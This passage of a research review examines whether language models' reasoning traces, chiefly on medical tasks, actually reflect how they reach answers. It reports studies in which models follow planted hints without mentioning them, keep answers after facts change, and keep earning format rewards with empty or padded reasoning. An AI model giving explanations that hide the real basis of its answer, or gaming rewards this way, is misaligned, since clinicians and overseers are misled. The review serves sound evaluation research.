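Wang and colleagues also report a different measure, an "inconsistency rate" of about 25%. This is the share of trace-answer pairs in which the trace's advantage and the answer's advantage have opposite signs. Their model writes several traces for each question and then several answers from each trace. Each answer has its own advantage, and a trace's advantage depends on the average reward of its answers.

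Suppose a model writes two traces about the patient with chest pain and gives four answers from each. Three answers from the first trace are right, and one from the second is right. The first trace is better than average and the second is worse, so the first trace's wrong answer and the second trace's right answer each have the opposite sign from their trace. These two of the eight trace-answer pairs count as inconsistent, a rate of 25%, even if no trace contradicts any answer.

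The actual rates were 25.65% for predicting a robot arm's path and 24.83% for locating objects in images. For both tasks, the prompt forbade any answer or conclusion between the thinking tags, but some of the printed traces contain one. The rates are calculated from rewards alone and do not measure whether a trace contradicts its answer, so they cannot be compared with the rates from judge models. They show how poorly the reward for one randomly sampled answer reflects the value of a trace. Ordinary GRPO relies on one answer per trace, so it will often discourage a useful trace when that answer is wrong.

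*Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) defines "mismatch" as flawed reasoning with a right answer or sound reasoning with a wrong one. In the first case, the reasoning may still agree with the answer if both rest on a lucky guess. The paper treats both kinds of mismatch as errors in the reward. When the researchers reversed 20% of rewards at random in mathematics training, GRPO failed to learn in the first 100 steps. Their remedy gives less weight to groups in which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. It assumes that errors in both directions are equally likely, but Huang and colleagues found one kind seven times as often as the other.

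### Empty reasoning that earns the format reward

A model can also avoid contradicting its answer by writing almost no reasoning. Yu and colleagues print a one-sentence trace for a number puzzle that only restates the task of finding the right number for each cell. The trace contains no conclusion, so Li and colleagues' method would record neither a match nor a mismatch, and Santano's would label it absent reasoning. Training with Dr. GRPO instead, a GRPO variant that does not divide advantages by the standard deviation, produced the same sentence.

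*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports that reasoning disappeared during training. Its 8B model reads a research goal and two ideas and predicts which idea will score better on a benchmark. The reward is 3 points for a right prediction and −3 for a wrong one. The thinking tags and the answer marker each add half a point if present and subtract half a point if missing. A right prediction therefore earns 4 points whether the thinking tags are empty or contain a careful comparison.

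The researchers first used DAPO, the GRPO variant also tried in Patho-R1, without SFT. Partway through training, the model stopped reasoning but still received the format reward. They then penalised responses shorter than 600 characters and adjusted the penalty for drifting from the original model. The model then repeated three or four sentences before its prediction, which can meet a minimum length without any reasoning.

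SFT on a small set of reasoning examples, covering 170 pairs of ideas, before DAPO kept the model's traces coherent until the end of training. Mule and colleagues base this on inspecting the traces and give no count. With Dr. GRPO, the traces still shrank to superficial justifications despite the earlier SFT. In some, the model preferred an idea for being "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

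The loss of reasoning did not lower accuracy on the main test. A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea with the two ideas shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. DAPO alone scored 72.7%, and SFT followed by DAPO scored 71.4%. Supervised training on answers alone scored highest, at 77.1%. A developer who tracked only the accuracy and format scores would not have noticed that the reasoning had disappeared.

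### When trace and answer agree

A trace can agree with the answer and still be false. Lee and colleagues trained models on explanations written by larger models that had been given the correct label. In samples of these explanations, 98% to 100% were consistent with the label, but only 80% to 86% were grounded, meaning the image supported their claims. The true gap may be smaller, because the judge of grounding was less accurate than the judge of consistency and tended to reject explanations that people accepted.

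Training on these explanations made the models' own explanations about 7 points more consistent with their answers than GRPO with a reward for the answer alone. This helps readers who want to know which decision an explanation supports. But an explanation can agree with the answer and still be false. For example, an X-ray model could describe a shadow that isn't there and then diagnose pneumonia from it.

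A trace can also agree with the answer because the model wrote it to fit. DRG-Sapphire, the hospital billing model, usually stated the code at the start of its trace and then explained it. Its explanation could match the code perfectly without having affected the choice of code. A consistency check cannot distinguish such an explanation from reasoning that led to the code, and a reward for consistency would be the same for both.

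## Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

One way to test whether a model uses its reasoning trace is to cut the trace short or add a false step, then let the model answer. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed that part of the trace. Another way is to change a clinical fact in the question and have the model start again. If the answer changes but the new trace never mentions the new fact, something that influenced the answer is missing from the trace.

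In most of these tests on multiple-choice medical questions, the answer depends little on the trace. On harder tasks, a false step in the trace leads to a wrong answer much more often. Both kinds of test are easy to overinterpret, because a model can repair a damaged trace and some changed facts are irrelevant to the answer.

### Changing a fact in the question

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to 14 models on four medical benchmarks, generating about 364,000 outputs. Nine are open models that reasoned only because they were prompted to. Two others, HuatuoGPT-o1 and an 8B Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs), had learned to reason in training. The remaining three are commercial models, including GPT-4o.

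A program edited the questions by changing the patient's age or sex, negating a finding ("reports" became "does not report"), or reversing a word for severity. The researchers then recorded whether the new trace mentioned the new fact and whether the answer changed.

One example question asks which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, the headache and nausea that people can get soon after climbing to high altitude. Llama-3.1-8B correctly chooses acetazolamide over dexamethasone, digoxin and diltiazem. The program then changes "acute" to "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different disease, in which people who have lived at altitude for years produce too many red blood cells. In its new trace, the model begins with "Mountain sickness, also known as acute mountain sickness", discusses treatment of the acute disease, and chooses acetazolamide again.

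The answer is still defensible because doctors have also used acetazolamide to treat the chronic disease. But the trace is about a disease that the question no longer mentions.

Most of the results looked like this one. The table shows how often each combination occurred across 10,615 edits.

| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Trace does not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

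Xu and colleagues call the 72.9% the chain-decoupling rate. It covers only the 11 open models, because the researchers saved the commercial models' answers without their traces. For nine of the 11, the rate was between 68% and 96%.

HuatuoGPT-o1 had a rate of 0.80, so training on long medical traces did not prevent the problem. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 had a much lower rate, 0.51, but this does not indicate better traces, because in another 35.8% of cases its answer changed while its trace left out the new fact. Its traces mentioned the new fact in 13.4% of cases, less often than the traces of five of the nine models without reasoning training.

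The researchers detected a mention by searching the trace for the new word. One of them checked a sample by hand and found that the search had caught 97% of the traces that took up the new fact, but about half of its detections were false. For example, when the new fact was a negated finding, any "does not" in the trace counted as a mention. Xu and colleagues therefore had a language model judge the traces by their meaning as well, and the overall rate changed little, to 74.3%. HuatuoGPT-o1's rate fell to 70.9%, partly because the judge recognised some paraphrases that the search had missed.

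### How much an unmentioned fact proves

Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions. For 98.5% of them, neither clinician thought the correct answer had clearly changed. This figure somewhat overstates how often the original answer still held, because about a quarter of the sample had only an irrelevant sentence added, and the stricter clinician called the answer ambiguous in 38.1% of cases. Keeping the original answer was still usually reasonable, so the criticism of the traces is that they fail to mention the new fact.

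How serious that failure is depends on which fact was changed. Roughly 60% of the edits changed only age or sex, as suggested by the frequencies Xu and colleagues report for how often the program could apply each kind of edit. The changes were large (a 70-year-old could become an 8-year-old), but a good explanation of how a drug works might not mention the patient's age. Some edits also produced questions that made little medical sense, and the stricter clinician judged 26.9% of the edited questions invalid.

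The chain-decoupling rate measures how often the trace fails to follow the question, so it also can't show whether the answer depends on the trace. In the mountain sickness example, the model may have misread the question, reasoned about the acute disease and chosen the drug on that basis. The trace would then accurately record the mistaken reasoning that led to the answer.

The 16.6% of cases in which the answer changed but the trace didn't mention the new fact are more direct evidence of unfaithful traces, because something about the edit affected the answer. But the cause may have been the new wording rather than the new fact. Xu and colleagues also added irrelevant sentences, such as one about a routine dental cleaning last month. For eight of the nine models without reasoning training, this changed 17% to 34% of answers, while reversing the severity changed only 4% to 14%. The two edits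 applied to different sets of questions, but many of these models clearly change their answers in response to irrelevant information.

Planting a hint in a question makes it much clearer what caused a model's answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical examination questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, and added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." When the hint named a wrong option, the models chose it 74%, 80% and 85% of the time. Without hints, they had answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly, so they would rarely have chosen those options on their own.

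ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half the cases. The explanations were part of ordinary responses, not traces between thinking tags, but the result is still strong evidence that a model's medical reasoning can omit the actual reason for its answer.

A model's internal activations can also contain signs of error that are missing from its written trace. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of a 3B model solving mathematics problems. The classifier separated right traces from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.95, while the model's stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 for right traces and 4.55 for wrong ones.

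### Damaging the trace

Editing the trace tests more directly whether the answer depends on it. Xu and colleagues cut traces short, deleted a step, changed a number, swapped neighbouring steps or inserted a neutral remark. Each model then continued from the edited trace and gave an answer. The median change in accuracy across the 14 models was about zero, and the change was at most 1.7 percentage points for 12 of them. Accuracy rose from 55% to 56% for HuatuoGPT-o1 and stayed at about 60% for the distilled DeepSeek-R1.

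Answers can change even when accuracy doesn't. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and damaging its traces turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy is still 60% but 20 answers have changed. Something like this happened when Xu and colleagues cut the traces short, which changed 11% to 53% of answers in the seven models for which they give figures.

Many of the other edits were mild. The number edits changed a randomly chosen number by one to seven, and one neutral remark was that the question uses standard notation. None of the edits argued for a wrong diagnosis, so even a model that relied on its trace would often have had no reason to change its answer.

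The models could also repair the damage, since they kept reasoning afterwards. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested this in nine reasoning models, using mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine could solve. They inserted wrong steps, false facts or unrelated text into the traces and had each model continue eight times. In most conditions, the models still solved nearly every problem in a majority of attempts.

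The continuations show that these models got the right answer by noticing the error and dealing with it, rather than by ignoring the trace. After a Wikipedia passage about slavery appeared in the middle of a number puzzle, one model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and that it should refocus. Expressions of doubt became more common right after the insertions. Recovery also took extra work, as inserting Wikipedia text made the mathematics traces 53% to 665% longer, depending on the model.

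The trace affected these models' answers, partly through its style. Rewording it without changing its content reduced accuracy more than most of the errors did. The rewording removed phrases like "wait" and "let me check", and the models then wrote fewer of them. The share of sentences expressing doubt fell from 15.3% in ordinary traces to 7.6%, and seven of the nine models wrote shorter mathematics traces.

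The ability of the model that finished the trace mattered even more. The strong model QwQ-32B solved 97.1% of the problems when it took over damaged traces from a 1.5B model. The 1.5B model solved 67.1% when it took over QwQ-32B's traces, barely more than the 65.3% it solved with its own.

Xu and colleagues also compared prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning. Across the nine open models not trained to reason, median accuracy was 0.4 points lower with reasoning, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 12.1 points. They did not report this comparison for HuatuoGPT-o1 or the distilled DeepSeek-R1, so the result cannot be extended to models trained to reason.

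Afolabi and colleagues hid one reasoning step at a time in the three commercial models and asked for the answer again. Hiding a step changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps. The other 90% could still matter. If a trace lists two findings that each point to appendicitis, hiding either one may change nothing, while hiding both might change the answer.

The paper also reports that removing steps helped more often than it harmed, but the two rates come from groups of very different sizes. The harm rate covers questions the models had answered correctly, and the help rate covers those they had answered wrongly, of which ChatGPT had only eight. Overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points when steps were missing, so the removals harmed slightly more answers than they helped.

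*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, calls this experiment the closest existing clinical test of faithfulness, but notes that it is small and uses only multiple-choice questions. The review found no clinical study that intervened on a model's internal representations.

### Before and after outcome-only training

These medical tests examine finished models, so they can't show how reinforcement learning affected the traces. Yu and colleagues applied two measures to the traces of their 3B model before and after outcome-only training on each of 40 puzzle tasks.

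Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the trace affects the model's confidence in its final answer. The researchers cut the trace after each token and force the model to answer. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the final answer after the first $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ its probability after the whole trace of $T$ tokens. Then

$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,p_T)$$

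JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model's final diagnosis is appendicitis. If its probability of giving that answer is 0.9 at every point in the trace, CIR is 0. If the probability is 0.2 during the first half and 0.9 from then on, the divergence (with natural logarithms) is about 0.28 in the first half and 0 in the second, so CIR is about 0.14.

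Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether the trace is clear enough for someone else to reach the same answer. A program deletes the answer from the trace, and GPT-4o-mini then predicts the answer twice, once from the trace alone and once from the trace and the question. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. A trace that lists pain in the lower right abdomen, fever and a raised white cell count could pass, while one that contains only "I will compare the findings with each option" would probably fail. The measure is lenient because a trace can pass without including every step.

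The tasks come from Reasoning Gym and range from geometry to rotating grids of numbers. Training improved accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, so the model had largely settled on its answer before writing the trace. Traces that were influential and clear before training tended to remain so afterward.

Larger gains in accuracy tended to accompany larger gains in SR (rank correlation 0.57), but not reliably larger gains in CIR (0.17). Both measures rose consistently only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. A developer therefore can't assume that the trace has become more important to the answer just because accuracy has risen.

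On the tasks where both measures ended low, the model had done about as well when trained to answer directly, so it could earn the accuracy reward even if its written reasoning had little influence on the answer.

Yu and colleagues found that a small amount of supervised fine-tuning helped. For eight tasks where both measures had been near zero, they first trained the model on reasoning traces without the final answers, taken from o3-mini, a stronger model. They then applied the same reinforcement learning.

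| Example traces | CIR after training | SR after training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 | about 0.3 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 | about 0.5 to 0.63 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 | about 0.5 to 0.63 |

The paper reports the accuracy figures for 64 and 512 examples together, so they are given here as a range. Two or eight examples also raised both measures, though by less. Adding CIR or SR to the reward also improved the traces without lowering accuracy or requiring example traces. It did not reliably improve accuracy on tasks where the model was almost never right before training.

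Many diagnosis systems learn from example reasoning traces before reinforcement learning, so their traces may influence their answers more than those of a model trained on outcomes alone. But this effect is more likely in puzzles with exact intermediate steps than in diagnosis. HuatuoGPT-o1 learned from thousands of example traces, yet when a fact was changed, its own traces rarely reflected the change.

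### Harder tasks

A trace should matter more when the model can't reach the answer directly. Jia and Mu (2026) tested this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, replaced one step in its reasoning with a false one, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. The questions came from grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), examinations in many subjects (MMLU) and difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

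| Test | Normal accuracy | Wrong answer after a false step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The mathematics edits changed numbers or operations, while the other edits made false statements in words. That difference doesn't explain the pattern, because false statements led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of cases on GSM8K. Among the MMLU subjects, the rate was 18.4% for clinical knowledge and 25.0% for anatomy. Both rates are much higher than for easy arithmetic, but the model still recovered from at least three out of four false steps.

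The tests probably differ less than the table shows. On BIG-Bench Hard, the automatic scoring sometimes marked right answers as wrong. When two people labelled a random sample of 60 continuations from the three tests, the rates were 0%, 15% and 24%. The tests were in the same order as in the table, but the sample was small.

Another possible explanation is that a model is easier to mislead when it is unsure of an answer, whether or not it normally relies on its own reasoning. Under either explanation, someone checking a diagnosis can expect an error in the trace to be more likely to affect the answer when the case is hard for the model.

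Jia and Mu also tested a 7B version of the distilled DeepSeek-R1, which gave wrong answers after only 2.7% of the false steps on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. They attribute this to self-checking learned from DeepSeek-R1's training. However, they edited only the steps that the model wrote after the closing thinking tag, so the model may have relied on the unedited trace between the tags. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether answers depend on that trace.

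A trace can also be useful without being valid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes very small models trained on mathematics problems paired with traces from unrelated problems. The models never wrote a valid trace, yet they answered 82% of new problems of the same kind correctly. Even for models trained on proper traces, 31.6% of correct answers on the hardest problems followed an invalid trace.

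### Using the reasoning or deferring to the text

A model that follows an edited trace may be using it as its own reasoning, or it may be deferring to any text that looks authoritative. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these explanations in two medical vision-language models, LLaVA-Med (7B) and MedGemma (4B). The questions are about radiology images, and the main results come from those with a fixed set of answers, mostly yes or no.

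GPT-4o-mini changed one clinical detail in each model's reasoning and recorded the answer that the edited reasoning implied. For example, removing the mention of a lung mass could change the implied answer from "yes" to "no". The researchers then gave the model the same edited text in two ways, presenting it in the prompt as evidence to trust and placing it between thinking tags as if the model had just written it. The table shows how often the model gave the implied answer.

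| Edited text presented as | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the prompt | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| The model's own trace | 73.5% | 61.6% |

Harmless paraphrases in the same positions changed at most 3.3% of answers, so the models were responding to the clinical detail. Testing LLaVA-Med only with evidence in the prompt would suggest that it mostly ignores such reasoning, while the other method suggests the opposite.

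Deference explained part of MedGemma's behaviour. When the researchers removed the instruction to trust the evidence, the share of changed answers fell from 55.9% to 46.9%. MedGemma also followed a note slightly more often when the label attributed it to a senior radiologist (46.1%) than to a medical student (42.5%). LLaVA-Med showed neither effect clearly, but it followed the text much less often when the label was "Your own earlier finding" (18.4%) than when it was "Evidence" (38.0%). Telling a model that it wrote a text evidently has a different effect from putting the text where the model's reasoning would be.

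The 73.5% doesn't establish that LLaVA-Med's normal answers depend on its normal reasoning. The model usually wrote a justification of about eleven words without thinking tags, and the researchers then put that text between the tags. LLaVA-Med was also right on only 57.2% of yes-or-no questions, so many of its answers may have been easy to change. Both models followed the edited evidence more often when a blank grey image replaced the scan, with MedGemma's rate rising from 55.9% to 68.3%.

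How often the models followed an edited trace depended heavily on which detail was changed. When the edit changed whether a finding was present, LLaVA-Med followed the trace 86.0% of the time and MedGemma 74.3%. Such an edit often amounts to stating the answer to a yes-or-no question. When the edit swapped left and right, the rates were only 17.2% and 47.4%, based on 29 and 38 cases. The trace had the least influence on the answer for this detail, where a mistake can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong part of the body.

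## What clinicians find when they read the reasoning

A reasoning trace can contain unsound medical reasoning even when it agrees with the model's answer, or even determines it. Researchers usually check for this by asking clinicians to read the trace. The clinicians find many flaws, including in explanations of correct diagnoses. Their judgments are uncertain evidence because most studies use only a few readers and at most about a hundred cases, and the readers can disagree widely. Experiments on whether written reasoning leads doctors to accept a wrong diagnosis have had mixed results.

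Clinicians' reviews of model reasoning are still uncommon. *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025) found that the vast majority of work on medical models examines only their conclusions.

### Infertility: four methods and two specialists

In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) compared automatic scores with specialists' opinions, using 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu, China, and an 8B medical model. For each patient, the model writes four passages of reasoning and then gives five answers. Two are diagnoses: the type of infertility and an initial diagnosis. The other three are the treatment, the drug regimen for stimulating the ovaries, and the starting dose of gonadotropin, a hormone used in that regimen.

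The researchers tested four methods on 821 patients:

- SFT on the doctors' recorded decisions, with reasoning written by ChatGPT-4o.
- GRPO, starting from the SFT model, with five outputs per case.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO), which also starts from the SFT model and trains it to prefer the better of two responses.
- The SFT model with treatment guidelines added to its prompt and no further training.

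The GRPO reward was

$$r=0.2\,r_{\mathrm{type}}+0.3\,r_{\mathrm{treatment}}+0.3\,r_{\mathrm{regimen}}+0.2\,r_{\mathrm{dose}}$$

The first three terms are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The dose term is 1 if the dose is within 25 units of the recorded dose, 0.5 if it is within 50, and 0 otherwise. If the model gets the type and treatment right, chooses the wrong regimen and misses the dose by 40 units, it scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.6. The content of its reasoning doesn't affect the score. Neither does the initial diagnosis, because doctors word it too variably for a simple match.

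| Measure | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Type of infertility | 92.57% | 92.57% |
| Treatment | 73.81% | 76.49% |
| Regimen | 63.70% | 62.36% |
| Average of these three | 76.69% | 77.14% |
| Initial diagnosis, at least one cause right | 87.45% | 89.40% |
| Initial diagnosis, all causes right | 16.08% | 20.32% |
| Average dose error (units) | 43.88 | 44.94 |

GRPO had the best average of the four methods but led SFT by less than half a point. Its gain on treatment was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Two of the four rewarded answers became slightly worse, while the initial diagnosis, which was not rewarded, improved.

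Two specialists in reproductive medicine, both authors of the paper, then reviewed the SFT and GRPO models' responses for 100 of the cases without knowing which model had written each one. They also saw a third response, which combined the plan in the patient's chart with reasoning that ChatGPT-4o had drafted and specialists had edited. They chose the SFT model's response as best in 51.2% of cases, the GRPO model's in 26.2% and the chart-based response in 22.6%.

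The ratings on a five-point scale were much closer. For reasoning, SFT averaged 4.17 and GRPO 4.08. For the feasibility of the treatment plan, SFT averaged 4.21 and GRPO 4.09. Neither difference was significant after correction. The reviewers found unsupported content slightly less often in GRPO's responses (30 of 200 judgements, or 15%) than in SFT's (37 of 200, or 18.5%). Most of this content was harmless, such as an invented breast cyst, but the specialists classed 10 of the 67 instances as potentially unsafe.

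### Why the specialists may have preferred SFT

Liu and colleagues call the result an "alignment paradox", in which training improves the scores and makes the reasoning worse. They argue that GRPO rewarded only the final answers, so the model was not rewarded for preserving the reasoning it had learned by imitation. That fits how the reward works, but it remains a hypothesis because they did not train a version that also rewarded the reasoning. The GRPO training cases were also weighted towards rare treatments and the SFT model's mistakes, and this selection could also have changed the model's writing.

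The reviewers' preference for SFT over GRPO is uncertain. One reviewer chose SFT 77.5% of the time and the other only 54%, so most of the effect comes from one person. The two gave the same score in only 41% of ratings. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.05. Kappa can be misleading when nearly all scores are alike, and 86% of these were 4 or 5. Two measures designed for that situation gave 0.26 and 0.32, which are still low. The researchers describe the clinical findings as exploratory, and all the records came from one hospital.

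The specialists' feasibility scores had almost no relation to whether the plan matched the doctors' recorded decisions. SFT plans with exactly the right dose averaged 4.23 and the others 4.19, while for GRPO the averages were 4.07 and 4.10. Liu and colleagues conclude that the specialists judged the plan as a whole, which is possible, since several plans may suit one patient. But the specialists may also have favoured responses that were more convincingly written, in which case their preference would reflect how plausible a response sounded.

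The study shows that two models with almost the same automatic scores can produce explanations that at least one specialist finds clearly different in quality. It can't show whether the reasoning improved the decisions, because both models wrote reasoning before answering.

### Where "95% accurate, 68% wrong" comes from

*Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reasoning models across the sciences, cites a reasoning model that reached 95% accuracy in medical diagnosis although 68% of its logic was clinically incorrect. The figures come from *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning* (Maharana, Verma and colleagues, 2025), a study of rheumatoid arthritis, and they show less than the survey suggests.

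The original study tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and other general models, none of them trained to reason before answering. In the single-model set-ups, the prompt instructed the model to give only the diagnosis. A separate prompt then supplied a diagnosis and requested reasons for and against it. The explanations were therefore justifications written after the diagnosis and could not have led to it.

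The 95% accuracy came from the best of 24 combinations of model and set-up. About 85% of the patients in the dataset had rheumatoid arthritis, so always giving that diagnosis would have been about 85% accurate. The experts read explanations for only ten patients, five with the disease and five without. For those ten, the table shows the percentage of diagnoses that were right and the percentage of explanations that the experts rated fully correct.

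| Set-up | GPT-4o: diagnosis | GPT-4o: explanation | Gemini 2.0 Flash: diagnosis | Gemini 2.0 Flash: explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 90 | 40 | 90 | 10 |
| One model with past cases | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Two models in turn | 90 | 20 | 90 | 10 |
| Three models in turn | 90 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

On average, 70% of these explanations were not fully correct. The paper reports 68% but doesn't show how it calculated that figure. The flawed group includes explanations with only minor flaws. If those count as acceptable, Gemini's average rises from 25% to about 53%.

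The flaws can be serious. In one case with a "major flaw", Gemini justified a correct diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis in a 45-year-old woman partly on the grounds that her pain increased with activity and eased with rest. According to the prompt, the disease causes the opposite pattern. Gemini also cited a "prior diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis", but the patient's form lists only earlier pain and swelling, so it may have used the diagnosis it had just received as evidence for that same diagnosis.

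The same group later tested six models, including some trained to reason, on 50 new cases in *Right Diagnoses For the Wrong Reasons* (Verma, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). Three rheumatology doctors rated the explanations. DeepSeek-R1-70B was the most accurate at 82%, but this is no better than always diagnosing the disease, which 84% of the patients in the full dataset had. The doctors rated 28 of its 50 explanations correct. Two other reasoning models, QwQ and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had only 6 and 10 correct explanations. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is not a reasoning model, had the most, with 36.

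Raters judged 25% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's explanations correct in the first study and 72% in the second. The studies used different cases, raters and rating scales, and the large gap suggests that no single percentage describes how often a model's medical reasoning is wrong. Both studies do support the weaker claim that models often give a flawed explanation for a correct diagnosis.

### Errors in DeepSeek-R1's traces

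*Medical reasoning in LLMs* (Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar, 2025) contains the closest reading of traces written before the answer. The full DeepSeek-R1 model correctly answered 93 of 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, and a clinician among the authors examined the traces for the seven it got wrong.

In the first case, a three-week-old baby is vomiting bile. The clinician found that the model fixed on duodenal atresia, a complete blockage of the bowel present from birth, and gave too little weight to the normal prenatal ultrasounds and the timing of the symptoms, which a complete blockage would have caused much earlier. The correct cause was a malformed pancreas.

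The paper also reports that this trace reached the right option before the model output the wrong one, so the case is an example of both poor reasoning and a trace that was better than its answer. Moëll and colleagues argue that a clinician who could read the trace might have caught the mistake.

In four of the other errors, the model identified the condition but chose the wrong next step. For a patient whose leg had lost its blood supply, it recommended surgery but skipped the immediate dose of heparin, a drug that stops clots from growing. For a patient with porphyria cutanea tarda, a disease that causes blisters in sunlight, it rejected the standard treatment of drawing blood because the patient's iron stores were normal, although it works in such patients too. Scoring only the name of the disease would have missed these errors.

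Wrong answers had longer traces, averaging 8,118 characters compared with 3,648 for right ones, probably because hard questions produce both long traces and mistakes. The researchers suggest treating traces under 5,000 characters as more reliable. They derived that threshold from the same 100 questions, only seven of which the model got wrong, so it needs testing on new cases.

Other clinicians have found similar errors. In *DeepSeek-R1 outperforms Gemini 2.0 Pro, OpenAI o1, and o3-mini*, two ophthalmologists classified the reasoning errors of four models on eye disease questions. On diagnostic questions, the two most common causes of error in every model were ignoring an important part of the patient's history and an important sign. The ophthalmologists agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.885. Classifying an error may be easier than rating an explanation's quality. In *Do I Trust the AI?*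 (2026), physicians who assessed the diagnostic reasoning of language models reported that the models often named the right disease, even a rare one, without adequate evidence for it. For a patient whose kidneys had failed after heart failure, one model suggested a large infusion of fluid, which can overload a weak heart.

Terms such as "anchoring bias" come from research on human doctors. Moëll and colleagues stress that they apply them to the text of the trace and don't mean to attribute human thinking to the model.

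Knowing whether an answer is correct can also affect how a clinician reads a trace. Moëll and colleagues gave the seven failed questions to ChatGPT-4o, prompting it to reason between thinking tags, and it got six right. A physician judged that the reasoning met all the criteria for those six questions but not for the one it got wrong. That judgment may be accurate, but a reader who knows that an answer is wrong has a reason to look harder for a flaw.

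In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), two physicians compared reasoning traces from two methods. In each pair, both diagnoses were right or both were wrong, so neither method could benefit from having the better answer. The physicians read only 12 pairs.

### What reasoning rubrics measure

With a rubric, raters score a list of specific things instead of giving a general impression. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* reviews several rubrics that medical schools developed for trainees. The IDEA tool scores a trainee's patient notes on four elements: a summary that interprets the case, a list of possible diagnoses, an explanation of the reasoning, and the alternatives considered. Agreement between raters was moderate, at 0.53 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A revised version, R-IDEA, has the same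 four elements and reached 0.84. A tool like this might have made the infertility ratings more consistent.

R-IDEA measures how well someone has written down their reasoning, but not whether that reasoning led to the diagnosis. Suppose a model explains why a patient with sudden chest pain and unequal blood pressure in the two arms has an aortic dissection. It could earn full marks by summarising the findings well and giving reasons for rejecting a heart attack and a blood clot in the lung, even if the diagnosis was fixed before it wrote anything. R-IDEA also doesn't test whether the model would change its diagnosis if the blood pressures were equal, whether its confidence is justified, or whether it can follow a disease through years of records. These tools assume that people's explanations describe their thinking, which is already doubtful for trainees and more so for language models.

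The Script Concordance Test covers one of these gaps. Test-takers see a possible diagnosis and a new finding, then rate how much the finding raises or lowers the probability of the diagnosis, from −2 to +2. Their score depends on agreement with a panel of experts. According to the review, McCoy and colleagues gave 750 such questions to ten models in 2025. Even the reasoning models did much worse than on ordinary examinations, and the models chose the extremes too often and "no change" too rarely. However, the test scores only the rating, not a free-text trace.

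Newer rubrics for language models, some of which also serve as training rewards, list the points a good answer to a particular case must contain. The review describes a 2026 study by Ismail and colleagues, with five hard cases and 184 criteria, in which leading models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those essential for safety. Weighting the criteria matters a great deal, because a plain count of the points covered would have hidden most of this problem.

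### Whether the reasoning changes a doctor's mind

If traces are often plausible and sometimes wrong, they might lead doctors to accept wrong diagnoses. An experiment to test this has to separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the diagnosis.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 28 physicians each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases. The physicians first gave a diagnosis unaided, then saw ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's o1 and answered again, and finally read the model's reasoning and answered a third time. Their scores rose significantly after they saw the list but not after they read the reasoning. The less experienced doctors gained the most, and the blood specialists did not improve significantly.

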